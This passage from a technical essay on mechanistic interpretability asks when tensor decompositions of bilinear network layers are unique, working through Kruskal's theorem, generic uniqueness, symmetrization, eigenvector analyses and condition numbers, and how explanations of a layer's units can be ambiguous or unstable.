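A decomposition that fails these tests can still have unique parts. Take four terms whose factors are linearly independent in the first two modes, but let the third and fourth terms share their third-mode factor:

T = a₁ ⊗ b₁ ⊗ c₁ + a₂ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ c₂ + (a₃ ⊗ b₃ + a₄ ⊗ b₄) ⊗ c₃.

If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are linearly independent, the eigenvalue argument gives four eigenvalues, two of which are equal. The eigenvectors for the other two are a₁ and a₂, so the first two terms are unique. For the repeated eigenvalue, every vector in the plane of a₃ and a₄ is an eigenvector. The sum in brackets is unique, but like any rank-two matrix, it can be split into two rank-one terms in many ways.

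The third factor matrix, with columns c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₃, is still unique. Kruskal's theorems about the uniqueness of a single factor matrix contained errors, which Domanov and De Lathauwer corrected. In one corrected version, C is unique if it has no zero column, k_A and k_B are both at least m = R − rank(C) + 2, and either rank(A) + k_B or rank(B) + k_A is at least R + m. Here m = 3 and k_A = k_B = 4, so rank(A) + k_B = 8, which is more than R + m = 7.

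Domanov and De Lathauwer also give a seven-term example in which this test fails because k_A and k_B are 4 and m is 5. A weaker condition still proves that C is unique, but the decomposition as a whole is not unique because C has two pairs of equal columns.

When a decomposition is used as an explanation, some claims about it can therefore be more secure than others. If the third mode is a layer's output, an analyst could say which output directions the terms write to, but not which inputs drive the third term and which the fourth. The analyst could also report those two terms as one block. More generally, Lovitz and Petrov prove that if their inequality holds for the full set of terms, even if it fails for some subsets, the terms of any other decomposition of the tensor with at most R terms can be split into at least two groups, each with the same sum as a corresponding group of the original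 terms.

### Almost all choices of factors

Most CP decompositions with moderately many terms are unique, including many that fail Kruskal's condition. Generic uniqueness means that, for a given tensor size and number of terms, the decomposition is unique for all choices of factors except a set of measure zero. When it holds, factors drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, give a unique decomposition with probability one.

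Counting free parameters gives an upper limit on the number of terms, R, for which a decomposition can be generically unique. Each term of an I × I × I tensor has 3I entries in its factors, but two of these only set how scale is divided among the factors, so the term contributes 3I − 2 free parameters. If R(3I − 2) exceeds I³, the number of entries in the tensor, there are more unknowns than equations and generic uniqueness is impossible. For large I, the limit is roughly I²/3 terms. Borsoi and colleagues report that algebraic geometers have established generic uniqueness almost up to this limit, for every R below ⌈I³/(3I − 2)⌉ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table compares the largest number of terms that each approach allows.

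| Size of tensor | Eigenvalue argument | Kruskal's theorem | Generic uniqueness, by this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 × 5 × 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 × 10 × 10 | 10 | 14 | 34 |
| 100 × 100 × 100 | 100 | 149 | 3,354 |

The last column gives a generic result, which guarantees that exceptions are rare but doesn't identify them. The eigenvalue argument and Kruskal's theorem, in the other two columns, apply to one given tensor, whose factors the analyst can check. The 5 × 5 × 5 tensor built from powers of t has two disjoint seven-term decompositions, although almost all seven-term decompositions of that size are unique. Its k-ranks are as large as vectors of length five allow, so checking them would not have revealed the second decomposition.

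Lovitz and Petrov cite a proof that Kruskal's theorem establishes uniqueness for almost every tensor of a given rank, provided the tensor is large enough for the theorem's condition to hold at all. For a particular 10 × 10 × 10 tensor with between 14 and 34 terms, however, an analyst needs another test of uniqueness.

Generic uniqueness concerns tensors built from random factors. A tensor with random entries can have too many terms for its decomposition to be unique. For example, a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor with random complex entries has rank 36 with probability one. At that rank, 36 terms have 36 × 28 = 1,008 free numbers to match 1,000 entries, so the decomposition isn't unique. Having three modes is therefore not enough to make a tensor's parts identifiable, because the tensor must also have fewer terms than a random one of its size.

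Training also does not draw a network's factors at random. Two hidden units with proportional weights, or a unit whose weights are all zero, have probability zero under a Gaussian distribution, but a training procedure that favours small or redundant weights can produce either. A generic theorem makes it reasonable to expect uniqueness for a trained layer, but an analyst has to examine that layer's factors to establish it.

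## Do the uniqueness theorems apply to the layers of a trained network?

A bilinear layer stores the tensor T = Σᵣ wᵣ ⊗ uᵣ ⊗ vᵣ, with one rank-one term for each hidden unit. If the weights satisfy Kruskal's condition, no other set of as many or fewer rank-one terms sums to T. But an explanation of what the layer does has to start from its outputs, and many tensors give the same outputs.

### The part of the tensor that affects the outputs

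Output i of a bilinear layer is Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, Tᵢ₁₂ and Tᵢ₂₁ affect the output only through their sum. Symmetrization replaces each such pair of entries with their average. For example, the slice with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both give 2x₁x₂. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors agree.

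Symmetrization turns the rank-one term of a hidden unit into

w ⊗ Sym(u ⊗ v) = ½ w ⊗ u ⊗ v + ½ w ⊗ v ⊗ u.

If u and v are proportional, the result still has rank one. Otherwise, the matrix Sym(u ⊗ v) has rank two, as *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari et al., 2026) shows. The two terms on the right share the factor w, and a CP decomposition with a shared factor is never unique. Kruskal's theorem can therefore establish the hidden units as the unique terms of the stored tensor, but not of the symmetrized one.

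The small layer from the first section shows how much difference this makes. The table compares it with another layer.

| | Unit 1 | Its output weights | Unit 2 | Its output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | x₁x₂ | (2, 1) | (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) | (0, 1) |
| Alternative layer | x₁x₂ | (2, −½) | (2x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) | (0, ½) |

Both layers compute y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂². For x = (3, 1), both give (6, 11). In each layer, the factors of every mode are linearly independent, so all three k-ranks are 2 and the stored tensor has only one CP decomposition. But when both inputs are positive, the unit x₁x₂ raises the second output in the original layer and lowers it in the alternative one.

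There are infinitely many other versions with two units. Every linear combination of x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² is a product of two linear expressions, so any two independent combinations can serve as the units. The uniqueness theorem holds for each stored tensor, but it describes how one network stores the function. That may be all an engineer needs to edit that network, but it doesn't show that the function itself has these two parts.

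### Quadratic forms with one output

With a single output, the symmetrized tensor is a symmetric matrix M, and the layer computes the quadratic form xᵀMx. Arefin and colleagues call a unit tied if u = v, so that its value is (u · x)², and untied if u and v may differ. Tied units occur in practice. For example, a layer that squares the output of a ReLU behaves like a set of tied units across inputs that activate the same units.

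Two tied units can compute x₁² + x₂² by squaring one input each. They can also compute it as

(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² + (0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)²,

or as the sum of squares along any other pair of perpendicular axes. This is the rotational freedom of matrices again. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, doesn't remove it, because all these versions have input weights of the same total squared length. The equal coefficients aren't essential either. The form x₁² + 2x₂² has perpendicular eigenvectors along the axes, but it also equals (x₁/√2 + x₂)² + (x₁/√2 − x₂)².

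Untied units add another kind of ambiguity, because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). The left side describes two units that each measure one quantity. The right side describes one unit that multiplies two. A polynomial has only one factorization into linear expressions, apart from order and scale, so the single untied unit is unique. That stops being true when there are two of them:

(a + b)(a − b) + (c + d)(c − d) = (a + d)(a − d) + (c + b)(c − b).

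Both sides equal a² − b² + c² − d². On the left, a and b share a unit, while on the right, a and d do. The function gives no reason to prefer either pairing.

### What a second output adds

Suppose the layer computes both y₁ = x₁² + x₂² and y₂ = x₁² + 2x₂². If every unit is tied, the two outputs together determine the axes. A weighted sum of the rotated squares above, with weights p and q, contains the mixed term 0.96(p − q)x₁x₂. This term vanishes only if p = q, and the sum is then a multiple of y₁, so the rotated squares cannot produce y₂. The eigenvalue argument rules out all other axes. The symmetrized slices are the identity matrix and the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, so the only possible input factors are the eigenvectors of the second matrix, which are the two axes.

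*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three inputs, two squared units and two outputs. The units are unique if their input vectors are linearly independent and the 2 × 2 matrix of output weights is invertible.

The condition that every term is a square can't be dropped. Let P = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and Q = (x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ − 2x₂). Then

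y₁ = (5P − 2Q)/3 and y₂ = 2P − Q.

So two untied units also compute both outputs exactly, and neither isolates x₁ or x₂. If the architecture forces u = v, the squares are the only two-unit explanation. An ordinary bilinear layer doesn't force this, so an analyst who requires squares is adding an assumption, as is one who requires non-negative factors.

### Counting mechanisms

It is tempting to count a layer's mechanisms by finding the smallest number of units that can do its job. Arefin and colleagues work out this number exactly for one output. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of M. The smallest number of tied units is

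rank(M) = n₊ + n₋,

and the smallest number of untied units is

max(n₊, n₋).

For tied units, the result follows from the rank of a matrix, since each square contributes a matrix of rank one. For untied units, the key is the identity

(u · x)(v · x) = ¼((u + v) · x)² − ¼((u − v) · x)².

Each untied unit contributes at most one positive and one negative square, so m units can't produce more than m positive or m negative eigenvalues. This bound can be reached because one untied unit can account for a positive and a negative eigenvector together, with one more unit for each eigenvector left over. A form with five positive and three negative eigenvalues therefore needs eight tied units but only five untied ones. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the number of units needed is the same for both kinds.

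Arefin and colleagues tested these numbers by fitting layers to six quadratic forms with eight inputs. The error stayed close to the variance of the target when the layer had one unit fewer than predicted, but fell to the limits of the computer's precision when it had the predicted number.

So the same function has eight mechanisms or five, depending on what counts as a mechanism. The numbers n₊ and n₋ are more trustworthy than either total because, by Sylvester's law of inertia, they stay the same under every invertible change of coordinates, including a change of units. A claim like "this output depends on five positive and three negative quadratic terms" can be identifiable even though the individual terms are not.

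The counts assume that inputs can vary freely. Many transformers rescale each input vector to a fixed length before the layer, which can change the counts. For example, if x₁² + x₂² always equals 2, then x₁² − x₂² equals 2x₁² − 2, so one squared unit and a constant can replace the positive and negative terms.

Refitting a layer with fewer and fewer units is also an unreliable way to count the units it needs, because the optimizer may miss a solution that exists. Arefin and colleagues trained a small layer with eight SwiGLU units and then fitted new layers of several widths to it. Eight units are enough for an exact copy, but the typical eight-unit fit had a relative error of about 0.10. At ten units the error dropped to about 0.0001, so an analyst relying on the fits would have wrongly concluded that the layer needs ten units.

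The formulas are exact only for a layer with one output. With several outputs, they give a lower bound on the number of units, because the layer needs at least as many units as any single combination of its outputs does.

### A layer with 768 inputs

The layers of GPT-2 Small have 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs. In a bilinear layer of that shape, no k-rank can exceed 768, so the three k-ranks add up to at most 2,304, but Kruskal's condition requires a sum of at least 2 × 3,072 + 2 = 6,146. With the same number of inputs and outputs, the theorem would cover at most 1,151 hidden units.

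Generic uniqueness holds for many more terms, up to about 196,800 for a 768 × 768 × 768 tensor. The layer has less than 2 percent that many. But this limit applies to tensors without symmetrization, so it again concerns the stored weights and not the function.

If all the units are tied, each one still contributes a single rank-one term after symmetrization. Kruskal's theorem then applies to the function itself, with the same limit of 1,151 units, provided that the competing explanations also consist of squares. Usevich and colleagues state a version for units that raise a weighted sum to the power r. When there are more hidden units than inputs or outputs, it guarantees uniqueness for almost all weights if

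r ≥ (2 × hidden units − outputs) / (inputs − 1).

For the layer in question, the right side is 5,376/767, or slightly more than 7, so the units would have to compute eighth powers instead of squares to meet the condition. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Usevich and colleagues point to stronger results for squares. In networks whose layers never get narrower after the narrowest one, these results allow d(d − 1)/2 units, where d is the smallest width. That would be 294,528 units for d = 768, but the results don't directly cover this layer because it narrows from 3,072 units back to 768 outputs.

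For untied units, the eigenvalue argument still works if the vectors u and v of all the units are linearly independent. Each eigenvalue then occurs twice, and its eigenvectors span the same plane as the u and v of one unit. If no two output vectors w are proportional, these planes are unique, and so is the quadratic form that belongs to each plane. That form is a product of two linear expressions, which are unique up to order and scale because polynomial factorization is unique. The units are therefore unique among all sets of no more untied units, up to order, scale and the exchange of u and v. But in 768 dimensions, at most 384 units can meet the independence condition.

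| Object | Competing explanations | Argument | Largest number of units covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tensor | Any rank-one terms | Kruskal's theorem | 1,151 |
| Stored tensor | Any rank-one terms | Generic uniqueness | about 196,800 |
| Function | Tied units | Kruskal's theorem | 1,151 |
| Function | Untied units | Eigenvalues in pairs | 384 |

None of the limits for the function reaches 3,072 units, but this doesn't mean that the units are ambiguous. Each untied unit has 2,302 free parameters, so the layer has about 7.1 million, while its symmetrized tensor has about 227 million separate entries. The function therefore imposes far more equations than there are unknowns, and uniqueness for random weights seems plausible. By contrast, ambiguity was unavoidable in the two-input example with the alternative layer, where the two units had eight free parameters and the symmetrized tensor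 had only six entries.

Counting parameters can't prove that a decomposition is unique, however. In a layer with 768 inputs and one output, a quadratic form has 295,296 separate coefficients, and a sum of two squares has only 1,536 parameters. The decomposition of x₁² + x₂² is still not unique, because rotating the two axes gives a different pair of squares with the same sum.

An analyst can check a particular layer for this kind of continuous ambiguity by computing the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every entry of the symmetrized tensor with respect to each weight. If the only changes to the weights that leave the tensor the same, to first order, are rescalings within a unit, then no continuous family of other explanations passes through the stored weights. The sum x₁² + x₂² fails this test because turning both axes slightly doesn't change it. The test can't rule out a separate explanation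 elsewhere, and a Jacobian with seven million columns takes a lot of computation. But the test uses the layer's actual weights, so it doesn't rely on an assumption that they resemble random ones.

### Why trained weights may be exceptional

One reason to doubt that assumption is that trained networks may be wider than their function requires. Usevich and colleagues prove that, with power activations, a network with more units than it needs in some hidden layer has infinitely many representations that differ in more than the order and scale of the units. For example, if a unit's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any values without changing the function. Theorems about almost all weights at a given width therefore don't cover a network with even one spare unit.

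Some direct evidence indicates that trained bilinear layers differ from random ones. For one output feature of a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found a symmetric matrix with two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, that stood out from the others. A random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same spread would be unlikely to have such outliers. In their image classifiers, weight decay pushed the many small eigenvalues towards zero but left the eigenvectors largely the same.

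This kind of structure doesn't by itself make the hidden units ambiguous. For example, the functions x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + 2x₂² are highly structured, and together they determine two tied units. But the more structure training creates, the less we can conclude about the result from a theorem about random weights.

### Eigenvectors for a chosen output

Pearce and colleagues avoid the hidden units altogether. They choose a direction p in the output space and add up the symmetrized slices with the entries of p as weights. This gives a symmetric matrix M(p), whose eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ satisfy

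p · y = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)².

The formula is exact, and no term involves two different eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors are unique up to sign. They don't depend on which of the equivalent layers the network stores, since those layers all have the same symmetrized tensor.

The team first applied this to classifiers of handwritten digits, using the output direction for each digit. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large enough to matter, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The leading eigenvectors of independently trained networks had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on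 the size of the network. This suggests that training tends to find similar functions, but it doesn't show that other decompositions of one network would fail.

Other decompositions exist for the same reason as before. Two terms with positive eigenvalues, such as the two for the top stroke of the 5, form a sum of two squares. An analyst can absorb the eigenvalues into the lengths of the vectors and then rotate the pair into infinitely many others with the same sum. The network determines this sum once the eigenvectors have separated it from the rest of the quadratic form, but the split into two detectors at these particular positions depends on requiring the vectors to be at right angles.

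The decomposition recovered the known answer in one test, where a classifier had to decide whether an image was similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. It gave one large positive eigenvalue and others close to zero, and the leading eigenvector matched the target picture. But the matrix was nearly rank one, so there was hardly a second term to mix with the first, and the experiment confirms the method in the one case where rotational freedom is absent.

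The language model has six layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Pearce and colleagues selected a sparse autoencoder feature that becomes active after words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. They describe the example as cherry-picked. This feature's matrix is the one with the outlying eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66. Using only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues, they predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, which rose to 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

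If a and b are the dot products of the input with the two eigenvectors, the two terms add up to roughly 0.64(a² − b²), which is 0.64(a + b)(a − b). Pearce and colleagues report that a sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally and cancels out, and that the output becomes large only when a negation is also present. A product behaves this way when one factor responds to sentiment and the other to negation. One unit that multiplies sentiment by negation is easier to interpret than two eigenvectors that each mix them. The case for the product being unique is also stronger, because a quadratic form with one positive and one negative eigenvalue has only one factorization. Ignoring all the smaller eigenvalues is still an approximation.

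The pattern extends beyond this example. In three language models, a single eigenvector predicted the activations of autoencoder features with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. These correlations cover only inputs on which the feature is active. They also depend surprisingly strongly on how long the autoencoder has trained. In one series, sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

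### How the eigenvectors change with the output

Different output directions generally have different eigenvectors. In the small layer with y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂², the eigenvectors for y₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to scale. For the combination y₂ − ½y₁ = x₁² − x₂², they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The eigenvectors rotate gradually as the combination changes gradually, and every direction in the input plane is an eigenvector for some combination. It is therefore meaningless to call an input direction special to this layer without specifying the output.

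Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors for different outputs overlap. They wanted to use the eigenvectors to construct patterns that would make the classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one, but an image along one eigenvector can also activate eigenvectors of other digits. So for each of ten leading eigenvectors, they computed a pattern whose dot product with the other nine is zero. The pattern for a 3 worked as an attack, although it no longer looked like a 3.

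The matrix for a single digit is partly arbitrary, even though the digits seem to be the natural output directions for a classifier. The network turns its ten outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same quadratic form to all ten outputs therefore changes the matrix and eigenvectors of every digit without changing any prediction. Weight decay probably keeps this common part small. Taking the difference between two digits' outputs avoids the problem, as Pearce and colleagues do in the test with the target picture.

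The inner layers of a deep network have no natural list of outputs, so the team takes the directions from sparse autoencoders. If training the autoencoder with another seed changes an atom, the matrix and its eigenvectors change too, however exact the final step is.

When no output features are available, Pearce and colleagues apply an SVD to the whole symmetrized tensor, reshaped into a matrix with one row per output. In the digit classifier, the most important output direction roughly separates digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. This method replaces the analyst's choice of output with a second orthogonality requirement.

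Combining the eigenvectors for all the outputs gives an exact sum of rank-one terms for the whole layer, but the sum is very long. The digit classifier would have up to 10 × 512 = 5,120 terms. A layer with 768 inputs and outputs would have up to 589,824, compared with its 3,072 hidden units. Kruskal's theorem does not guarantee uniqueness for a sum so much longer than the shortest one.

### Several layers

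A stack of layers contains more information about its units than a single layer does, because later layers depend on what earlier ones compute, but it also has more places for ambiguity to arise. Usevich and colleagues study networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix and raising every entry to a fixed power r, so all the units share the same activation function. Reordering the units of a hidden layer doesn't change the function the network computes, and neither does multiplying a unit's input weights by α and dividing its output weights by αʳ.

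Identifiability can be global or finite. A type of network is globally identifiable if almost all choices of weights have only one representation, apart from harmless changes. It is finitely identifiable if almost all choices have finitely many, again apart from harmless changes. Finite identifiability rules out continuous mixing but still allows more than one explanation, possibly many.

Their main theorem shows that a deep network is finitely identifiable if each pair of neighbouring layers is finitely identifiable when treated as a small network of its own. The number of inputs to each small network is set to the smallest width that the deep network has had up to that point, because narrow early layers limit the variety of signals that reach the later ones.

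It follows that a network is finitely identifiable with squares alone if no layer is wider than the one before and every layer has at least two units. But if the network has a single output, the last power must be at least three, as the sum x₁² + x₂² shows. Layers can also widen again after a bottleneck if the powers are high enough for the widths. Usevich and colleagues extend the results to networks with constant offsets.

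Whether these deep networks are also globally identifiable is an open conjecture. It can't hold for every single choice of weights, as one of their examples shows. The two outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)²

come from a network that first squares x₁ and x₂, then takes the sum and difference of the squares, and squares again. Another network of the same shape first squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Half the sum of these squares is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. Squaring both gives (x₁² + x₂²)² and 4x₁²x₂², and subtracting the latter from the former gives (x₁² − x₂²)².

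Every pair of neighbouring layers in these networks is unique when considered separately, but the networks' first layers detect different things. The conjecture is that such coincidences have probability zero. This would be less reassuring for a trained network than for a random one, because training can push weights towards simple and symmetric values.

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, look for a condition that can be checked on given weights. They replace the power activation with a general polynomial σ with σ(0) = 0 and leave out constant offsets. Rescaling a unit's input weights can then no longer be offset by rescaling its output weights, because σ(αz) is usually not a multiple of σ(z), so only the order of the units remains free. They call a unit inactive if all its input weights or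 all its output weights are zero, and redundant if another unit in its layer has the same input weights. They want to prove that the weights are identifiable if and only if the network has no inactive or redundant units.

Their argument works backwards from the output. Suppose two networks compute the same function, and let pⱼ and qₖ be the polynomials that enter the last activation in each. Subtracting one network from the other gives a weighted sum of the σ(pⱼ) and σ(qₖ) that equals zero. If applying σ to distinct polynomials always gives linearly independent functions, the terms can cancel only if every pⱼ equals some qₖ. The last hidden layers then agree up to the order of their neurons, and the same reasoning applies to the layer before.

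For deep networks in general, the required independence is itself a conjecture. Kohn and colleagues prove it in enough special cases to establish the theorem for four kinds of network:

- networks in which every hidden layer has one unit,
- networks with one hidden layer of n units, if the degree of σ is at least 7n²,
- deep networks whose activations increase steeply in degree from layer to layer, and
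- deep networks with certain specific activations, such as (z + 1)ʳ − 1 for large enough r.

These results hold for every choice of weights without inactive or redundant units, so the weights don't need to be random, but the results assume a high degree. For one hidden layer of 3,072 units, the bound of 7n² is about 66 million. A much lower degree may be enough, but some minimum is unavoidable, because the two squares in x₁² + x₂² are ambiguous even though neither is inactive or redundant. The low degree that lets us write a bilinear layer as a small tensor also makes it easier for different units to produce the same function.

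### Ordinary activations

Most networks use activations that aren't polynomials, and strong uniqueness results for some of these are decades old. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function computed by a one-hidden-layer tanh network determines the network's weights up to the order and signs of its units, as long as no smaller network computes the same function. Usevich and colleagues credit Charles Fefferman with the first such result for deep tanh networks, under mild assumptions about the weights. For ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero, Kohn and colleagues describe the question as challenging and the known results as partial.

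A curved activation helps identify a layer's units because it contains terms of many degrees, and the same units must fit all of them. Arefin and colleagues construct a SwiGLU layer that computes (SiLU(x₁) + SiLU(2x₁))x₂, where SiLU is the smooth activation that SwiGLU uses. A single untied unit can produce the layer's quadratic part, 1.5x₁x₂, or its part of any other degree taken alone. But no single SwiGLU unit can match all the parts together, because the activation fixes the ratios between them. An analyst who kept only the quadratic part would therefore find one unit, although the layer needs two.

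## Does uniqueness survive when the decomposition is only approximate?

The weights of a bilinear layer with 3,072 hidden units give an exact sum of 3,072 terms. An explanation that a person can follow must have far fewer terms, perhaps 50, and a sum S of 50 terms will usually only approximate the layer's tensor T. If the factors of S satisfy Kruskal's condition, no other 50 terms add up to S. But another 50-term sum S′ may be just as close to T. If S and S′ each differ from T by 5 percent of T's size, they can differ from each other by up to 10 percent, and theorems about exact equality don't cover that case. For the explanation to be nearly unique, two sums that nearly agree must also have nearly the same terms.

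Sampling creates the same problem. Janzamin, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, describe a simple model of documents in which the probabilities of all triples of words form a tensor with one rank-one term for each topic. An analyst has to estimate these probabilities by counting words in a finite collection of documents. *A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (2016) notes that people rarely have the true low-rank tensor but still want to interpret its terms.

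### Small gaps and large rotations

Let T have two slices. T₁ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and T₂ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1 + δ. The eigenvalues of T₂T₁⁻¹ are then 1 and 1 + δ, so the decomposition

T = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 1 + δ)

is unique for every δ other than zero, however small.

Adding an error ε to both off-diagonal entries of T₂ keeps the eigenvectors perpendicular but turns them by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2ε/δ. If ε is much smaller than δ, θ is about ε/δ radians.

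| Gap δ | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006° | 0.06° | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 0.06° | 0.6° | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 5.7° | 31.7° |

In the bottom right corner, the error is only 0.7 percent of the size of T, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, but it turns the factors most of the way to 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, they would respond to the sum and difference of the inputs instead of to single inputs.

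If the error has opposite signs, ε in one corner and −ε in the other, the eigenvalues become complex once ε exceeds δ/2, and the tensor no longer has any decomposition into two real terms. For δ = 0.01, an error of 0.4 percent is enough to cause this.

The same symmetric error also turns the singular vectors of a matrix with singular values 1 + δ and 1 by the angle θ. More generally, theorems by Chandler Davis and William Kahan (1970) and by Per-Åke Wedin (1972) limit the angle to a small multiple of the error divided by the gap to the nearest other singular value.

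The relevant gap between singular values depends on which singular vectors an analyst treats as a group. With singular values 10, 9.99 and 1, an error of 0.01 can rotate the first two singular vectors by tens of degrees within the plane they span. That plane tilts by less than a tenth of a degree, because the gap between 9.99 and 1 is large. CP terms with nearly equal eigenvalues form similar blocks, and the sum of a block can be stable even when the individual terms are not.

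The negation feature from the previous section shows that the kind of error also matters. Its matrix has eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66, which are 1.28 apart, but its singular values, 0.66 and 0.62, are only 0.04 apart. A symmetric error of 0.01 turns the two vectors by about half a degree, while an antisymmetric error of the same size turns them by about 13 degrees. Symmetrizing the tensor first removes antisymmetric errors, so it also makes these eigenvectors more reliable.

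### A version of Kruskal's theorem that tolerates errors

k-rank depends on whether columns are linearly independent, not how close they are to being dependent, so it treats the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) exactly like two perpendicular vectors. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) replaces k-rank with a robust k-rank, which is the largest k such that the smallest singular value of every set of k columns is at least 1/τ, for a chosen τ. For (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the smallest singular value is about 0.005, so the robust k-rank is 2 only if τ is at least about 200.

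For their theorem, suppose that a decomposition with R terms satisfies Kruskal's inequality with robust k-ranks in place of the ordinary ones, and that no factor in it is longer than a fixed bound. Take any other sum of at most R terms, also with bounded factors, that differs from the first by at most ε. After reordering and rescaling, each of its factor matrices then differs from the original one by at most ε′, provided that

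ε ≤ ε′ / (R⁶ P).

P is a polynomial in the dimensions, the bounds on the factors and the values of τ.

The permitted error therefore shrinks only polynomially as the tensor grows. Proving this took a new argument. Bhaskara and colleagues found that the natural way to adapt Kruskal's induction multiplies the error at every step, so the initial error would have to be exponentially small. The result means that a polynomial number of samples is enough to recover the terms of many hidden-variable models.

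For an explanation with 50 terms, R⁶ is about 16 billion. Guaranteeing the factors to within 0.1 would require an error below 10⁻¹¹, even if P were 1. An error of 5 percent is far too large. The bound is a worst case, and actual decompositions may be much more stable, but an analyst can't cite this theorem as evidence that a rough fit has the right terms.

### The condition number of a decomposition

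A condition number measures the stability of one given decomposition. Small changes to a, b or c change the rank-one term a ⊗ b ⊗ c. To first order, the possible changes in the term form a linear space, called its tangent space. If a small change in one term nearly cancels a small change in another, the terms can change a lot while their sum barely changes.

Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*, turn this into a formula. Choose an orthonormal basis of each term's tangent space and set all the basis vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The condition number is

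κ = 1 / (smallest singular value of U),

and for small errors

change in the terms ≲ κ × change in the tensor.

In the example with two slices, κ is 4.4 for δ = 1 and 284 for δ = 0.01. When δ = 0.01, errors of 0.001 in the two off-diagonal entries change the tensor by 0.0014, so the terms can change by up to 0.40 in total. They change by 0.28, and each term has a size of only 1.4.

The same formula also applies to rotational freedom. For a matrix a₁ ⊗ b₁ + a₂ ⊗ b₂, both tangent spaces contain a₁ ⊗ b₂, because changing b₁ in the first term or a₂ in the second can produce it. The columns of U are therefore linearly dependent, so κ is infinite. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven prove that this happens whenever a decomposition belongs to a continuous family with the same sum. The previous section's Jacobian test for a layer's hidden units checks for such a family, while the condition number also indicates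 how close a decomposition is to having one.

Large condition numbers are common enough to matter. *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019) reports the result given in its title. The typical condition number can still be moderate when the average is infinite. If δ in the example is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the median of κ is about 7, but the average is infinite because κ grows like 1/δ near zero. An analyst therefore has to compute κ for the specific decomposition being used.

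Even a moderate κ is a problem when the fit is rough. Two sums that each miss T by 5 percent can differ from each other by 10 percent. With κ = 10, the rule would then allow the terms to change by as much as the size of the whole tensor, which is too loose a limit to be useful. The rule is also strictly valid only for small errors that leave the number of terms unchanged. Even a small κ doesn't exclude a different decomposition far from the first, because κ describes only decompositions near it.

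### When there is no best approximation

So far the discussion has assumed that a best approximation by a sum of R terms exists. For matrices one always exists, and the truncated SVD provides it. De Silva and Lim (2008), in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, show that one may not exist for tensors.

The polynomial x²y is a small example. Suppose we may use only cubes of weighted sums of x and y, which correspond to rank-one terms with the same factor in every mode. Two cubes are enough for the approximation

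((x + hy)³ − x³) / (3h) = x²y + hxy² + h²y³/3.

The error shrinks to zero as h does. This follows from the definition of a derivative, since x²y is one third of the derivative of (x + hy)³ with respect to h at h = 0. But h can't be zero, and de Silva and Lim prove that no two rank-one terms add up to x²y exactly. The tensor of x²y has rank three, but its border rank, the smallest number of rank-one terms that can approximate it arbitrarily closely, is two.

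The table shows the values at x = y = 1, where x²y equals 1.

| h | (x + hy)³/(3h) | −x³/(3h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.44 | −3.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 34.34 | −33.33 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 334.33 | −333.33 | 1.001 |

The separate terms become less informative as the fit improves. For h = 0.001, both terms depend almost entirely on x, with opposite signs, and neither looks like a detector of y. At x = 1 and y = 0, they contribute 333 and −333, so deleting either one would leave a large output where x²y is zero.

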